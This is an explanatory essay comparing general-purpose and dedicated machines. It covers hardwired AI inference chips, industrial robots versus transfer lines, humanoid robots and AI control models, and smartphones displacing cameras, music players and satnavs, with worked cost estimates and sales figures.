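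The Canadian start-up Taalas has gone further and built a language model into the chip itself. The circuits of its HC1 chip permanently hold the numbers that make up Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, so the chip doesn't have to fetch them from separate memory. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* reports the company's figure of 17,000 tokens (word fragments) a second for each user, almost ten times as fast as earlier systems. The owner can make small adjustments to the model but cannot replace it.

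Changing models therefore means making new chips. According to Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization*, Taalas lowers this cost by changing only 2 of about 100 layers, which takes about two months. If a full set of masks cost $10 million and every layer cost the same, masks for two layers would cost $200,000. Over a run of 10,000 chips, that would be $20 a chip, compared with $1,000 for a full set.

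Model size is a harder problem. HC1 uses 53 billion transistors for a model with 8 billion parameters, so a model with 800 billion would need about a hundred such chips. The first chip was also late, appearing in February 2026 with a heavily compressed model from July 2024 (Willison, 2026, *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*). A two-month process would shorten that delay, but buyers would still have to use one model long enough to recover the cost of the chips.

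In August 2026, AMD agreed to buy Taalas and said it planned to offer the technology alongside its GPUs (AMD, 2026). A data centre could then run a popular, stable model on hardwired chips and keep the GPUs for everything else. AMD has a similar arrangement with Cerebras, which makes very large AI chips. GPUs will handle the first stage of answering a request, and Cerebras' chips will generate the text.

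## Why have industrial robots not replaced fixed automation?

Factories still use fixed automation, machinery built to repeat one sequence of operations, for much high-volume work, although manufacturers have sold industrial robots since about 1960 and millions are now in use. Robots seemed to offer factories what the microprocessor offered electronics firms, a standard machine that each buyer could adapt with a program. This was attractive because a chip maker can spread the cost of one design over millions of buyers, whereas the builder of a production line for engine blocks usually sells it once.

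### Transfer lines and robot cells

On a transfer line for engine blocks, a rough casting enters the first station, where clamps hold it in place. A cluster of drills cuts many holes at once. One shaft drives all the drills through gears, so the holes come out parallel and equally deep. The drills withdraw, and the line moves every block forward by one station. Because all the stations work at the same time, a finished block comes off at the end of every cycle, however many operations it needs. Ayres puts the capacity of an engine plant at 120 units an hour for 20 years.

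However, because the stations are linked, a fault at one stops the others. Boothroyd Dewhurst's *Automatic Assembly*, a tutorial for cost-estimating software, gives the example of an assembly machine that works in the same way, with a two-second cycle and seven automatically fed parts in each product. If two parts in every thousand are faulty and each takes 30 seconds to clear, the machine loses an average of 0.42 seconds per product, or 17% of its running time. Designers can reduce the loss by leaving room between groups of stations to store half-finished parts, but that makes the line more expensive.

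A robot cell handles parts more as a human machinist would. *The Impacts of Industrial Robots* (Ayres and Miller, 1981) describes a typical cell, in which one robot stands among a lathe, a milling machine and a machining centre. The robot picks up a piece of metal from a known position, loads it into the first machine, moves it to the next when the cut is finished, and finally stacks it on a pallet. To switch to another part, the operator loads new programs and, if the shape is different enough, changes the gripper and the fixtures that hold the part.

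Cells of this kind suit batch production, in which a factory makes one product for hours, days or weeks and then changes to another. Ayres puts the typical batch at 10 to 300 large, complex parts or 300 to 15,000 small, simple ones. A skilled machinist can usually make a single part in less time than it would take to program a robot to make it. For very large quantities, a transfer line is faster and cheaper.

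### Why Ayres and Miller expected robots to spread

American industry had only about 5,500 robots at the end of 1981. Ayres and Miller thought robots were a poor choice for most mass production because they worked at about the speed of a person, and specialised machinery was much faster. But they cited an estimate that batch production accounted for 50 to 75% of the value of metal, electrical and electronic goods, so robots had a large market even without competing with transfer lines.

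Ayres and Miller distinguished two ways a robot can be flexible. It can do the same task on different products, such as welding several models of car body, or its owner can move it to a new task. The first kind of flexibility was common, but users told them that a robot usually stayed on one task, partly because it was hard to move.

Firms wanted robots more for lower labour costs than for flexibility. When Ayres and Miller's colleagues surveyed 19 firms that used robots and 19 that were considering them, both groups ranked lower labour costs first and flexibility fifth. Financial analysts often dismissed flexibility as "nebulous". *Programmable Automation Industries*, a 1984 chapter from the US Office of Technology Assessment, argues that firms overlooked its long-term benefits because they wanted investments to pay back quickly. But the analysts' doubts were reasonable, since most robots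 never changed jobs.

Ayres and Miller nevertheless expected robots to move into mass production eventually. Consumers wanted more variety and companies were replacing products sooner, so production runs would get shorter and the cost of retooling would matter more. Robots could also spare factories the high cost of custom-built machinery, because a robot maker could produce one standard arm in large numbers and each buyer could specialise it with software. Factories would then use mass-produced machines to make mass-produced goods, which Ayres and Miller called "a fairly revolutionary change".

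They also expected savings in making the machinery itself. Manufacturers made almost all industrial equipment in batches, which suited robots. If robots made that equipment cheaper, every industry that bought it would save money, including mass producers. Companies could also improve their products more often, because a new design would no longer mean scrapping the production line.

Ayres and Miller describe an early example from a Massey-Ferguson factory in Detroit. The company needed to make planetary pinion gears, small gears that turn around a central one in a tractor's transmission. It had planned a custom transfer line but found that three robot cells were cheaper and quicker to install. Robots could therefore beat fixed automation on initial cost alone, before any savings from switching them to another product. Ayres and Miller give no prices or volumes, so we can't tell how large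 the advantage was.

### What assembly costs by hand, by robot and by dedicated machine

The best-documented cost comparisons are for assembly. Boothroyd (1987), in *Design for Assembly*, estimated the cost of assembling a small product with four main parts and 20 screws, nuts and washers. The estimate was 98 cents by hand, about 38 cents with robots at 200,000 products a year, and about 14 cents with high-speed dedicated machines, but at 2.4 million products a year.

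Boothroyd chose a favourable volume for each method, so these figures do not show that dedicated machines are always cheaper than robots. If nearly all of the 14 cents was the fixed cost of the machinery, the same machinery would cost about $1.65 per product at 200,000 a year, far more than assembly by hand.

Boothroyd then redesigned the product to have only two parts, by combining the three sheet-metal parts into one and letting the fourth snap into place. Manual assembly now cost about 8 cents, and automation could save only about 4 cents of that. At 200,000 products a year, the saving would be $8,000, compared with $120,000 for the original design. The redesign also reduced the cost of the parts, so the product cost about $1.00 instead of $2.22. A manufacturer choosing between a robot and a dedicated machine might therefore do better to redesign the product and buy neither.

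A redesign can also favour the dedicated machine. The eight-part product in Boothroyd Dewhurst's tutorial includes a round plate with two holes. The feeder can't orient the plate by its outline, so five workers have to place the plates to keep up with the machine. With this design, assembling the product entirely by hand is cheaper for up to about 855,000 units over the product's life. If the designer trims the plate's edges to line up with the holes, the machine can place it without help, and the break-even point falls to 410,000 units.

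Whitney (2004), in *Economic Analysis of Assembly Systems*, gives simple formulas that show when a robot is the cheapest of the three methods. Suppose a product has N parts, each takes T seconds to add by hand or by robot, and the factory makes Q products a year. A worker costs L dollars an hour, and the factory charges a fraction f of the price of its equipment to each year's production. The assembly cost per product is

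- by hand: TNL / 3,600
- by fixed automation: fNS / Q, where S is the price of a station that adds one part
- by robot: fMTN / 7,200,000 + fNK / Q + wTNL / 3,600, where M is the price of a robot, K is the price of the tooling for one part, and w is the number of workers per robot.

There are 3,600 seconds in an hour and 7,200,000 in a year of single shifts. The formula for robots has three terms because the factory needs more robots as volume rises, a set of tools for each part regardless of volume, and some labour.

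Whitney's example has ten parts, five seconds a part, $50,000 a station, $10,000 of tooling a part, one worker for every four robots, and f = 0.38. The table adds an assumed robot price and varies some of these figures.

| Wage per hour | Price of a robot | Tooling per part | Products a year for which robots are cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | $50,000 | $10,000 | None |
| $30 | $50,000 | $10,000 | 210,000 to 640,000 |
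| $30 | $25,000 | $10,000 | 150,000 to 890,000 |
| $30 | $50,000 | $20,000 | 420,000 to 480,000 |

In the first row, hand assembly is cheapest up to about 910,000 products a year and fixed automation is cheapest beyond that, so robots are not the cheapest option at any volume. Higher wages create a middle range of volumes where robots are cheapest. Cheaper robots widen that range, as Ayres and Miller predicted, but more expensive tooling almost eliminates it.

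The calculation is only a rough guide. It allows fractions of a worker or robot, and it assumes that fixed automation needs no workers, which exaggerates its advantage. It also leaves out changes of product, which would usually help robots. Still, it shows why a fall in the price of robots might not be enough for them to replace fixed automation.

### Feeders, grippers and integration

An assembly robot needs a suitable gripper, a fixture to hold the product and usually a device that presents each part in the right position. For small parts this device is often a vibratory bowl, which shakes them up a spiral track and knocks off those facing the wrong way. A bowl shaped for one screw may not work for another.

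*The Role of People in Automated Assembly Systems* (Sprovieri, 2013) reports that feeding and placing a single part automatically can add tens of thousands of dollars to the cost of a system. A part that always lands on the same side is easy to feed, but one that can land on any of eight sides may need a person. People also throw out faulty parts without being asked. Engineers sometimes discover how many parts were faulty only after a machine has tried to force them into place.

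The arm can therefore be less than half of the total cost. An undated Engineers Edge guide puts it at 25 to 45% of the investment in many applications. Ayres reports that in the 1980s, the engineering for a new application could cost up to twice as much as the robot. This weakens Ayres and Miller's argument, because mass production lowers the price of the arm but not of equipment and engineering specific to one job. If the arm is a third of the total cost, halving its price reduces the total by only a sixth.

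The same costs return when the product changes. Suppose a $50,000 robot assembles ten parts, each with $20,000 of feeding equipment and tooling. A new product that shares four of those parts and needs six new ones requires $120,000 of new equipment, more than twice the price of the robot. Even if the factory already owns the feeders for both products, somebody has to swap them. Boothroyd, Dewhurst and Lennartz, in *Part Presentation Costs in Robot Assembly* (1985), found that these swaps could account for a substantial part of the cost of assembling batches with robots.

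This also explains why robots did better at welding and painting than at some other jobs. The robot uses the same tool on every car body, and the body is large and arrives in a known position. Changing models still requires new fixtures and programs, but not new feeder bowls for small parts.

### General Motors and Tesla

General Motors spent tens of billions of dollars on new plants and equipment in the 1980s, much of it on automation. Its Detroit-Hamtramck factory, which opened in 1985, had about 260 robots. Newspapers reported that robots painted each other instead of the cars, and for months the factory made only about half as many cars as planned. A California factory that GM owned jointly with Toyota, and that Toyota managed, used much less new automation. By the end of 1986, it was more productive than any of GM's other plants.

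GM's experience is better evidence of how hard it is to make many new machines work together than of how well robots themselves work. Car makers, including GM, kept using robots for welding and painting. The robots at Hamtramck also mostly did work that people would otherwise have done, so their problems are weak evidence of how robots compare with transfer lines.

Tesla had similar problems when it began making the Model 3. In April 2018 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that "excessive automation" had been a mistake and that "humans are underrated". The company removed a complicated network of conveyors and set up another assembly line in a large tent, where people did most of the work. It reached its target of 5,000 cars a week at the end of June.

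One of the failed robots was supposed to put fibreglass mats on the battery pack, but it struggled to pick up the soft material. Tesla then tested cars with and without the mats, found no difference in noise, and removed both the mats and the robot. Boothroyd's method starts with the same check, whether the product needs the part at all.

For its next car, the Model Y, Tesla used dedicated tooling to replace work that robots had done. The rear underbody of the Model 3 consisted of about 70 pieces of metal, which robots joined together. In the Model Y, Tesla replaced those pieces with one or two large castings. The dies that shape these castings can't make any other part, but using them eliminated most of the joining.

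### What surveys and robot counts can show

Ayres and Miller expected shorter product lives to favour robots, which should have made flexible equipment more common in the early 2000s. A study cited in Sprovieri's *Automated Assembly Systems* (2015) found that the average time before car makers replaced or substantially restyled a model fell from 7.5 years in 1970 to 3.1 in 2005. Yet in *Assembly* magazine's annual reader survey, the share of plants using programmable assembly systems fell from 39% in 2005 to 27% in 2014, while the share using fixed systems stayed at about 18%.

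The engineers Sprovieri interviewed found this puzzling. Bob Rice, whose company builds assembly systems, said it had about 100 robots on its factory floor, up from perhaps one a decade earlier. Robots had become so cheap that the company used them in place of pneumatic pick-and-place units, simple devices that use air pressure to move a part between two fixed points.

The survey and Rice's account could both be right. The survey counts plants, so a plant with one programmable system has the same weight as one with fifty. Its categories are also hard to apply. Andy Osterholzer, who runs another automation company, described a machine that assembles six versions of a rubber wheel for washers and dryers. It can switch among the six, but the owner could not use it for anything else. Some readers would probably call it programmable and others fixed.

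Robots are also useful inside such machines even when the product doesn't change. The builder of an assembly machine has to quote a price before knowing exactly how the parts will behave. In one of Osterholzer's projects, a plastic washer sometimes stuck to the tool that pressed it into place. The engineers reprogrammed the robot to tap the washer twice, which a pneumatic unit could not have done. So robots have replaced some of the fixed mechanisms inside these machines, but each machine still makes only one product or a small family of products.

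When a product has a very short life, people can be a better choice than either robots or fixed machinery. Rice said that a manufacturer making a product that will sell for only three months is better off with human operators, whom he called the most flexible equipment available. Ayres and Miller were right that greater variety would make fixed machinery less attractive, but people, rather than robots, could take over some of its work.

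The number of robots has nonetheless grown greatly. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, 59% of them in China, and had 5 million in operation. The federation's *Press Releases* (2026) put the world average at 152 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees and South Korea's at 1,066. Ayres and Miller's figures for the United States in 1981 imply about 3.5 per 10,000 production workers.

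These counts don't show that fixed automation is shrinking. The number of robots in operation rose by 9% in 2025, or roughly 410,000, so nearly a third of the year's installations only made up for robots that had left the count. Many of the other new robots do jobs that people used to do, or equip new factories that had no machinery to displace. Robots can also make fixed automation more useful, for example by loading and unloading transfer lines.

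Fixed automation can also decline without any increase in robots. Many newer engine plants use rows of computer-controlled machine tools instead of transfer lines, and machine tools don't count as robots.

The federation expects annual installations to reach 806,000 by 2029, partly because better machine vision and easier programming are reducing the cost of putting robots to work. As a trade body for robot makers, it has an interest in optimistic forecasts, and Ayres warned in the 1980s that market forecasts for automation had consistently been too high. But cheaper integration would reduce the robot's disadvantage more than another fall in the price of the arm would. For example, a robot that could see a loose screw in a box and pick it up would not need a vibratory bowl to feed it screws.

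## Can humanoid robots compete with dedicated machinery?

In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced a trial in which Apollo 2, a humanoid robot from the American company Apptronik, picked up loose parts without a bowl feeder to supply them. At Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, it took metal brackets from bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the production line needed them, a job called kitting. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes the trial as a proof of concept. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the model that controlled the robot by turning camera images and instructions into movements.

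People usually do kitting by hand, so Apollo 2 was competing with a worker rather than a transfer line. The argument over humanoids is partly about how much factory work people usually do by hand.

### The case for a human-shaped robot

Factories, warehouses and homes have aisles, shelves, doors and tools that suit a human body. A robot of similar size could work there without the owner rebuilding anything. Apptronik's Apollo is 5 feet 8 inches tall and can carry 55 pounds, according to NASA, which worked with the company on earlier robots. If one body suits many jobs, its maker can also build it in large numbers and spread the design cost across them, as Ayres and Miller hoped would happen with robot arms.

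Conventional robots got only part of that benefit, because each buyer still had to pay for feeders, fixtures and programming. Supporters of humanoids hope to avoid most of those costs by teaching the robot from examples. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of test tasks explains that a person remotely guides the robot through a task hundreds of times, and engineers then train a model on the recordings. He had expected tasks such as inserting a key to require force sensors, but robots managed them with cameras and more demonstrations.

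In the earlier assembly example, a $50,000 robot needed $200,000 of feeding equipment and tooling to handle ten parts. A humanoid that could do the same work from boxes of loose parts would replace both the robot and its equipment, so it would be worth up to $250,000 to that factory. If it took four times as long, the factory would need four of them, and each would be worth up to $62,500.

### Drexler's thousandfold advantage

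Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, thinks humanoids are a poor fit for mass production. In *Toward deep automation*, he imagines a product that takes 1,000 motions to make. A factory could use general-purpose robots that each perform all 1,000 motions, or pass the product along a chain of 1,000 simple devices that perform one motion each. If the devices and robots move at the same speed, the chain has the same output as 1,000 robots working in parallel. If each device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast, the chain delivers 1,000 times the output per dollar.

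The arithmetic is correct only for a chain that runs at full capacity. Suppose a robot costs $50,000, makes one motion a second and works 2,000 hours a year. It makes 7,200 products a year. The chain costs $500,000 and can make 72 million. A factory that needed only 7,200 would pay ten times as much for the chain and use it for only 12 minutes a year.

Drexler's ratio also leaves out the cost of designing and installing the devices. The table shows how much this could matter, with the other assumptions unchanged.

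| Cost of each device, installed | Cost of the chain | Products a year above which the chain is cheaper | Chain's advantage at full capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $500,000 | 72,000 | 1,000 times |
| $5,000 | $5 million | 720,000 | 100 times |
| $50,000 | $50 million | 7.2 million | 10 times |

The $50,000 in the last row is Whitney's assumed cost for a station that adds a part, which is probably too high for a single motion. The table also favours the robots by leaving out their tooling costs.

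Stoppages would reduce the advantage further. If each device jams once in 100,000 cycles, a chain of 1,000 linked devices jams once every 100 products. At ten products a second, the chain jams after every ten seconds of running. If each jam takes 30 seconds to clear, the chain runs only a quarter of the time. Storage between groups of devices would help, at extra cost.

These corrections do little to weaken Drexler's main claim, which is about motions that a factory repeats millions of times. But they show that the figure of 1,000 is closer to an upper limit than to a typical case. Drexler accepts that humanoids may have a role in places built for people, and calls them "a retrofit for the residual human jobs" in factories.

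Drexler also cites a robotic hand that cost €110,000 in 2022, including installation and training. This price is weaker evidence, because humanoid makers expect mass production to lower such prices.

### When AI makes special machinery cheaper to design

Drexler's more original point is that AI could lower the cost of designing dedicated machines. Given detailed instructions, computer-controlled tools and 3D printers can already make one-off parts with little labour. If AI produced the designs and instructions, a factory could afford dedicated machinery for much smaller production runs.

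An equal percentage cut in design costs would help dedicated machines more than humanoids, because fewer units share the cost of a dedicated design. For example, a dedicated machine might cost $500,000 to design and $500,000 to build, while a humanoid might cost $45,000 to build plus $5,000 as its share of a $500 million design. If AI cut both design costs by 90%, the dedicated machine would become 45% cheaper and the humanoid only 9% cheaper.

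The idea has some experimental support. In *Evolving Dexterous Robots from Scratch* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), software designed robotic manipulators for particular tasks without assuming fingers or a palm. The researchers then 3D-printed and assembled the best designs. One with two working appendages turned varied, unfamiliar objects at an average of about 13 turns a minute. A human-like hand that went through the same training could not turn any of them. But these are small laboratory devices, and designing one is far easier than designing a reliable production line.

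Here too, specialisation limited what a design could do. A four-appendage design turned cubes faster, at 1.78 radians a second, but failed with every other test object. Guo and colleagues also evolved a single body that could do four of the tasks in simulation, including turning objects and picking them up.

AI can also reduce the cost of general-purpose machines. Drexler cites a Chinese company whose chess-playing robot would have cost around $40,000 because of its arm. The company says that using AI in engineering cut the cost to $1,000. If AI also makes it cheap to teach a humanoid a new job, the humanoid's changeover cost will fall along with the dedicated machine's design cost, and it is unclear which will fall faster.

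### Trials in 2025 and 2026

In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) reviewed robots' performance task by task for Epoch AI. The table combines some of their cases with the Mercedes-Benz trial. Boston Dynamics' Stretch is a one-armed mobile robot, not a humanoid.

| Task and robot | Success rate | Speed | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting brackets, Apollo 2 | 96% | Not published | Trial on car production lines |
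| Handling parcels, Figure's humanoid | About 95% | A quarter of a worker's | One-hour demonstration |
| Plugging connectors into battery packs, CATL's humanoids | 99%, according to CATL | A worker's | Battery production |
| Unloading boxes, Stretch | Over 99% | Apparently faster than a worker's | Commercial warehouses |

The 96% success rate is hard to interpret. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out that Google DeepMind did not publish the number of attempts, the time they took or the pace of the line. If Apollo 2 succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be as low as 80%. It also matters whether an attempt means one bracket or a whole container. At 96% per bracket, a container of ten would be complete about two times in three.

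The trial is more informative about how long changeovers take. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) quotes Apptronik's chief executive as saying that a few weeks of additional training brought large gains, and that performance fell only slightly on the real line. A few weeks is short compared with building a custom machine, but long for a factory that changes jobs every day. Robots need less training if lower reliability is acceptable. Rivière and Denain report that the American company Physical Intelligence collected under nine hours of data for most of a set of difficult tasks, such as using a key, and its robots succeeded about 52% of the time.

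Robots are also improving quickly. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics 2.5 closed the lid of a toolbox in 93% of attempts and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%, while the earlier model it was compared with failed every attempt at both tasks.

General language models can now control humanoids too, at least in simulation. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested models on ten household and industrial tasks using a simulated Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid with 29 joints. Each model had five practice attempts at each task, then ten scored attempts in new scenes, for which it could keep its notes and code. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 scored attempts. It succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. Every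 model also reached its goal in every walking test.

Those four tasks seem to account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes, which would leave 21 successes in 60 attempts at the other six. Together, the models put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none of them got all the laundry into the washing machine. Tesla's battery-pack robot also had trouble with soft materials.

### One control model for many tasks, or one for each?

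The most careful comparison is *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), from the Toyota Research Institute. The team trained a model on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, including more than 500 tasks of its own, and compared it with models trained on one task each. The 1,800 real-world trials were randomised and blind.

After extra training on a specific task, called fine-tuning, the general model did better overall than models trained only on that task. In 16 simulated tasks under normal conditions, the fine-tuned model was clearly better in three and clearly worse in one. When conditions differed from those in training, it was clearly better in ten and clearly worse in one. It also needed fewer demonstrations to match the single-task models.

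Without fine-tuning, the general model only matched the single-task models in simulation and did worse in ordinary real-world tests, although a data-processing error may have lowered its scores. Broad training was therefore most useful as a cheaper starting point for building a specialised model. It raises the fixed cost shared by all tasks but lowers the changeover cost of each new one.

*UniDex-ViTac* (2026) reports a larger gap. Models trained on a single object succeeded 94% of the time on average, compared with 68% for one model covering all ten objects. But the single-object models received exact information about the object's state, which a real robot wouldn't have, so the gap is weak evidence of how much generality itself lowers performance. The researchers also used the single-object models' successful attempts to train the general model. A model that learned all ten objects together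 from the start succeeded 56% of the time.

新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes simulated tests in which four language models, trained mainly for other purposes, beat dedicated robot-control models at following instructions and judging space. But all four lost to a dedicated model, Paimon, at physical jobs such as opening doors and pouring. One of the four recognised a cooking pot but gripped it badly until given a hint to hold the handles.

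Newer language models may have closed that gap. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 above every dedicated control model on an index that combines several benchmarks. On five benchmarks Playground has followed since January 2025, the best model now succeeds at least 80% of the time on 43% of the tasks, up from 25% three months earlier.

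How well a language model can control a robot still depends largely on how engineers connect the two. Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller already trained to move the robot. That arrangement puts a specialised component under a general one, much as a smartphone's processor passes video to a dedicated circuit.

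### General software on a simple arm

General control software does not require a human-shaped body. Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs both Apollo 2, which has five-finger hands, and the Franka Duo, a pair of arms with two-finger grippers. With the previous version of the software, the simpler machine did at least as well on basic work. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that the Franka Duo succeeded 74% of the time at picking up and placing objects. Apollo picked objects up from a table 68% of the time and from the floor 46% of the time. The tests were not identical, so small differences mean little. On most of the harder jobs, such as tying a rubbish bag, five-finger hands succeeded only 32 to 44% of the time.

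Better software may weaken the case for one standard robot body. Gemini Robotics 2 can adapt to a new body in a few hours, according to The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. A factory could then choose the cheapest body for each job and still share the cost of the software. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* states that "No single robot fits every task". Robotics 24/7's *Apptronik unveils Apollo 2 humanoid robot* reports that Apptronik offers Apollo 2 on wheels as well as legs.

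Rivière and Denain conclude that the human form is rarely the best one for industrial work. Amazon's Vulcan, for example, is a fixed arm that handles a wide variety of goods at close to human speed. Legs are worth paying for where there are stairs or uneven ground, and human-like hands are worth paying for where the job involves tools made for people.

### Which jobs, and at what cost?

Drexler's argument fits products like screws and bottles, which factories make by the million in spaces designed around the machines. Humanoids have the strongest case where no single job would justify the cost of a dedicated machine. A small workshop might need an hour of gathering parts into kits, an hour of loading a lathe and an hour of packing each day. One robot could do all three if it were cheap to teach. But Rivière and Denain found that few demonstrations so far have shown robots transferring their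 skills to new objects and places without extensive retraining.

The cost of a task done by a robot is roughly

A / (H × n) + e + p × r,

where A is the yearly cost of the robot, H is its working hours, n is the number of tasks an hour, e is the computing cost of each task, p is the chance of failure and r is the cost of putting a failure right.

Suppose a worker who costs $30 an hour sorts 120 brackets an hour, or 25 cents per bracket. A humanoid costs $40,000 a year, works a quarter as fast and runs 6,000 hours a year (20 hours a day for 300 days). It sorts 180,000 brackets at 22 cents each. If it fails on 4% of them and each failure costs $1 of a worker's time, the total is 26 cents per bracket, excluding computing costs. The humanoid would be competitive despite being slow. If it worked a single shift of 2,000 hours a year, the cost would rise to 71 cents, so keeping the robot busy matters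 more here than eliminating the remaining failures.

A simple arm that did the same work for $20,000 a year would cost 15 cents a bracket, less than either. A dedicated machine costing $150,000 a year, with negligible running costs, would be cheaper than the humanoid above about 570,000 brackets a year. If AI halved the cost of that machine, as Drexler's argument suggests it might, that threshold would fall to about 290,000.

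Computing costs are significant when a large language model controls the robot directly. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (2026), Toropov tested GPT-6 Astra on a two-armed robot. The model succeeded in 90% of attempts at a task where conventional control software succeeded in 30%, but each attempt cost about $5, as much as ten minutes of the worker's time. Playground projects that within a year, if recent progress continues, the best system could finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark for about $12 each.

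At $12 a task, a general model is a reasonable choice for jobs that are rare or take a person half an hour. For a job that repeats, a factory would do better to pay once for a specialised controller. If the controller cost $20,000 to train and almost nothing to run, it would be cheaper after about 1,700 repetitions. A kitting robot handling 30 brackets an hour would reach that number in three days.

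## Why did the smartphone replace some devices and not others?

Smartphone owners who wanted driving directions already had the machine they needed, whereas a factory has to buy a humanoid robot before using it for anything. In August 2009 TomTom, a Dutch maker of car navigation units (satnavs), began selling its iPhone navigation software in the United States for $100. Two months later Google released a free navigation program for phones running its Android system.

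### What another function costs

Suppose a satnav costs $100 to make and, with a 50% markup, $150 to buy. The screen costs $25, the processor and memory $25, the battery and charger $10, and the case and assembly $15. A phone has all of these anyway. The remaining $25 covers the GPS receiver, which works out the car's position from satellite signals and costs $5, and the maps and software, which cost $20. A phone owner has to pay only for this last $25, which comes to $37.50 with the same markup, or $30 if the phone already has a receiver for other programs.

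TomTom charged much more than that, presumably because a cheap app would have taken sales from its own devices. Google had no satnav sales to protect and earned its money from advertising.

In general, suppose n devices each need common parts costing S, and device i also needs special parts and software costing xᵢ. Buying them separately costs nS + Σxᵢ. One phone that does all n jobs costs S′ + Σxᵢ, where S′ is the cost of common parts good enough for the most demanding job. The phone is cheaper if S′ is less than nS. Five devices like the satnav would contain $375 of common parts, so a phone maker could spend nearly five times as much as a satnav maker on the screen, processor, battery and case, and the phone would still cost less than the five devices.

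The comparison is different for a driver who doesn't own a smartphone and doesn't want one for anything else. For that driver, a $150 satnav is cheaper than a $500 phone. This may be one reason why satnav sales were still growing in Brazil, China, India and Russia when they were falling in Europe and North America, as Berg Insight's *Global PND shipments declined to 33 million units in 2011* (2012) reported. (PND stands for personal navigation device.)

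Music players had the same problem. In 2009 Apple sold an 8-gigabyte iPod nano for $149 and charged $100 for an extra 16 gigabytes in that year's iPhone. A thousand songs take up about 4 gigabytes, so an iPhone buyer could store them for about $25. Streaming later made even that storage unnecessary for many listeners, and it gave the phone another advantage because most music players had no mobile connection.

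The phone kept its advantage even as parts got cheaper, whereas cheaper motors weakened the home motor's. People carry their phones, and a second device takes up pocket space and needs charging however cheap it is. Switching tasks on a phone also takes only a few taps. *What's in a name?* (Han, Chung and Sohn, 2018) cites a study in which smartphone owners used their phones 85 times a day on average, and more than half of those uses lasted 30 seconds or less. Few people would get out a separate device for a task that short.

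### The sales record

The table gives worldwide sales in millions. The camera figures come from CIPA, the Japanese industry association, whose members make nearly all the world's dedicated cameras. "Compact" means a camera with a built-in lens. The music player figures are Apple's iPod sales only, for financial years ending in September. The satnav figures are Berg Insight's estimates.

| Year | Compact cameras | Interchangeable-lens cameras | iPods | Satnavs |
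|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 110.1 | 9.7 | 54.8 | – |
| 2009 | 96.0 | 9.9 | 54.1 | – |
| 2010 | 108.6 | 12.9 | 50.3 | – |
| 2011 | 99.8 | 15.7 | 42.6 | 33 |
| 2012 | 78.0 | 20.2 | 35.2 | 28 |
| 2013 | 45.7 | 17.1 | 26.4 | 22 |
| 2023 | 1.7 | about 6 | None | – |
| 2025 | 2.4 | 7.0 | None | – |

Total camera shipments peaked at 121.5 million in 2010. CIPA expected compact camera shipments to grow by another 6% in 2011, according to Imaging Resource's *2010 global digicam sales set new record*. By 2023, compact shipments were 98% below their 2010 level.

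The iPod figures understate the decline of dedicated players because they include the iPod touch, which ran most iPhone apps but could not make phone calls. By 2011, the iPod touch made up more than half of iPod sales. Apple discontinued the last iPod in 2022.

Analysts expected satnav sales to decline but underestimated how quickly. In January 2012 Berg Insight forecast sales of 23 million units in 2016. Sales fell below that in 2013. GPS World's *PND Shipments Fell to 22M Units, Despite Nav User Increase* gives Berg's revised forecast of 10 million for 2019.

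### Were phones the cause?

All of these markets stopped growing before most people had a smartphone. Only about a third of American adults owned one in 2011, yet iPod sales had peaked in 2008, and Navipedia's *Personal Navigation Devices* (2011) dates the decline of satnavs to 2009. Compact cameras also peaked in 2008, although they nearly matched that peak in 2010. Camcorders peaked even earlier. PetaPixel's *Japanese Government Says the Digital Camera Industry Is In Recovery* (2026) reports official figures for Japanese video camera production, which fell after 2005, two years before the first iPhone. Those figures cover only factories in Japan, so some of the fall may come from companies moving production abroad.

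Sales of compact cameras and satnavs also fell for many other reasons. The recession probably explains most of the fall in compact shipments in 2009, and an earthquake in Japan and floods in Thailand disrupted camera factories in 2011. Many drivers who wanted a satnav already had one, and car makers were fitting cheaper navigation systems. An analyst quoted in eWeek's *Smartphones, Tablets Eat into Personal Navigation Device Market* thought lifetime map updates also led people to keep their satnavs longer. TeleInfoToday also cites the European debt crisis and retailers' decision to give satnavs less shelf space.

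The same companies made compact and interchangeable-lens cameras, and the recession and the disasters of 2011 affected both. Yet from 2010 to 2012 compact shipments fell by 28% while interchangeable-lens shipments rose by more than half. We would expect this pattern if phones were the main cause of the fall in compact shipments, because phones threatened compacts first, as people used both for casual snapshots.

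Saturation can't explain the size of the fall either. Film camera shipments peaked at 36 million a year, according to PetaPixel's *Back Where We Started* (2021). Part of the digital boom came from people replacing film cameras, and that demand was bound to run out. If nothing else had changed, sales might then have returned to roughly the film-era level, but they fell to a twentieth of it.

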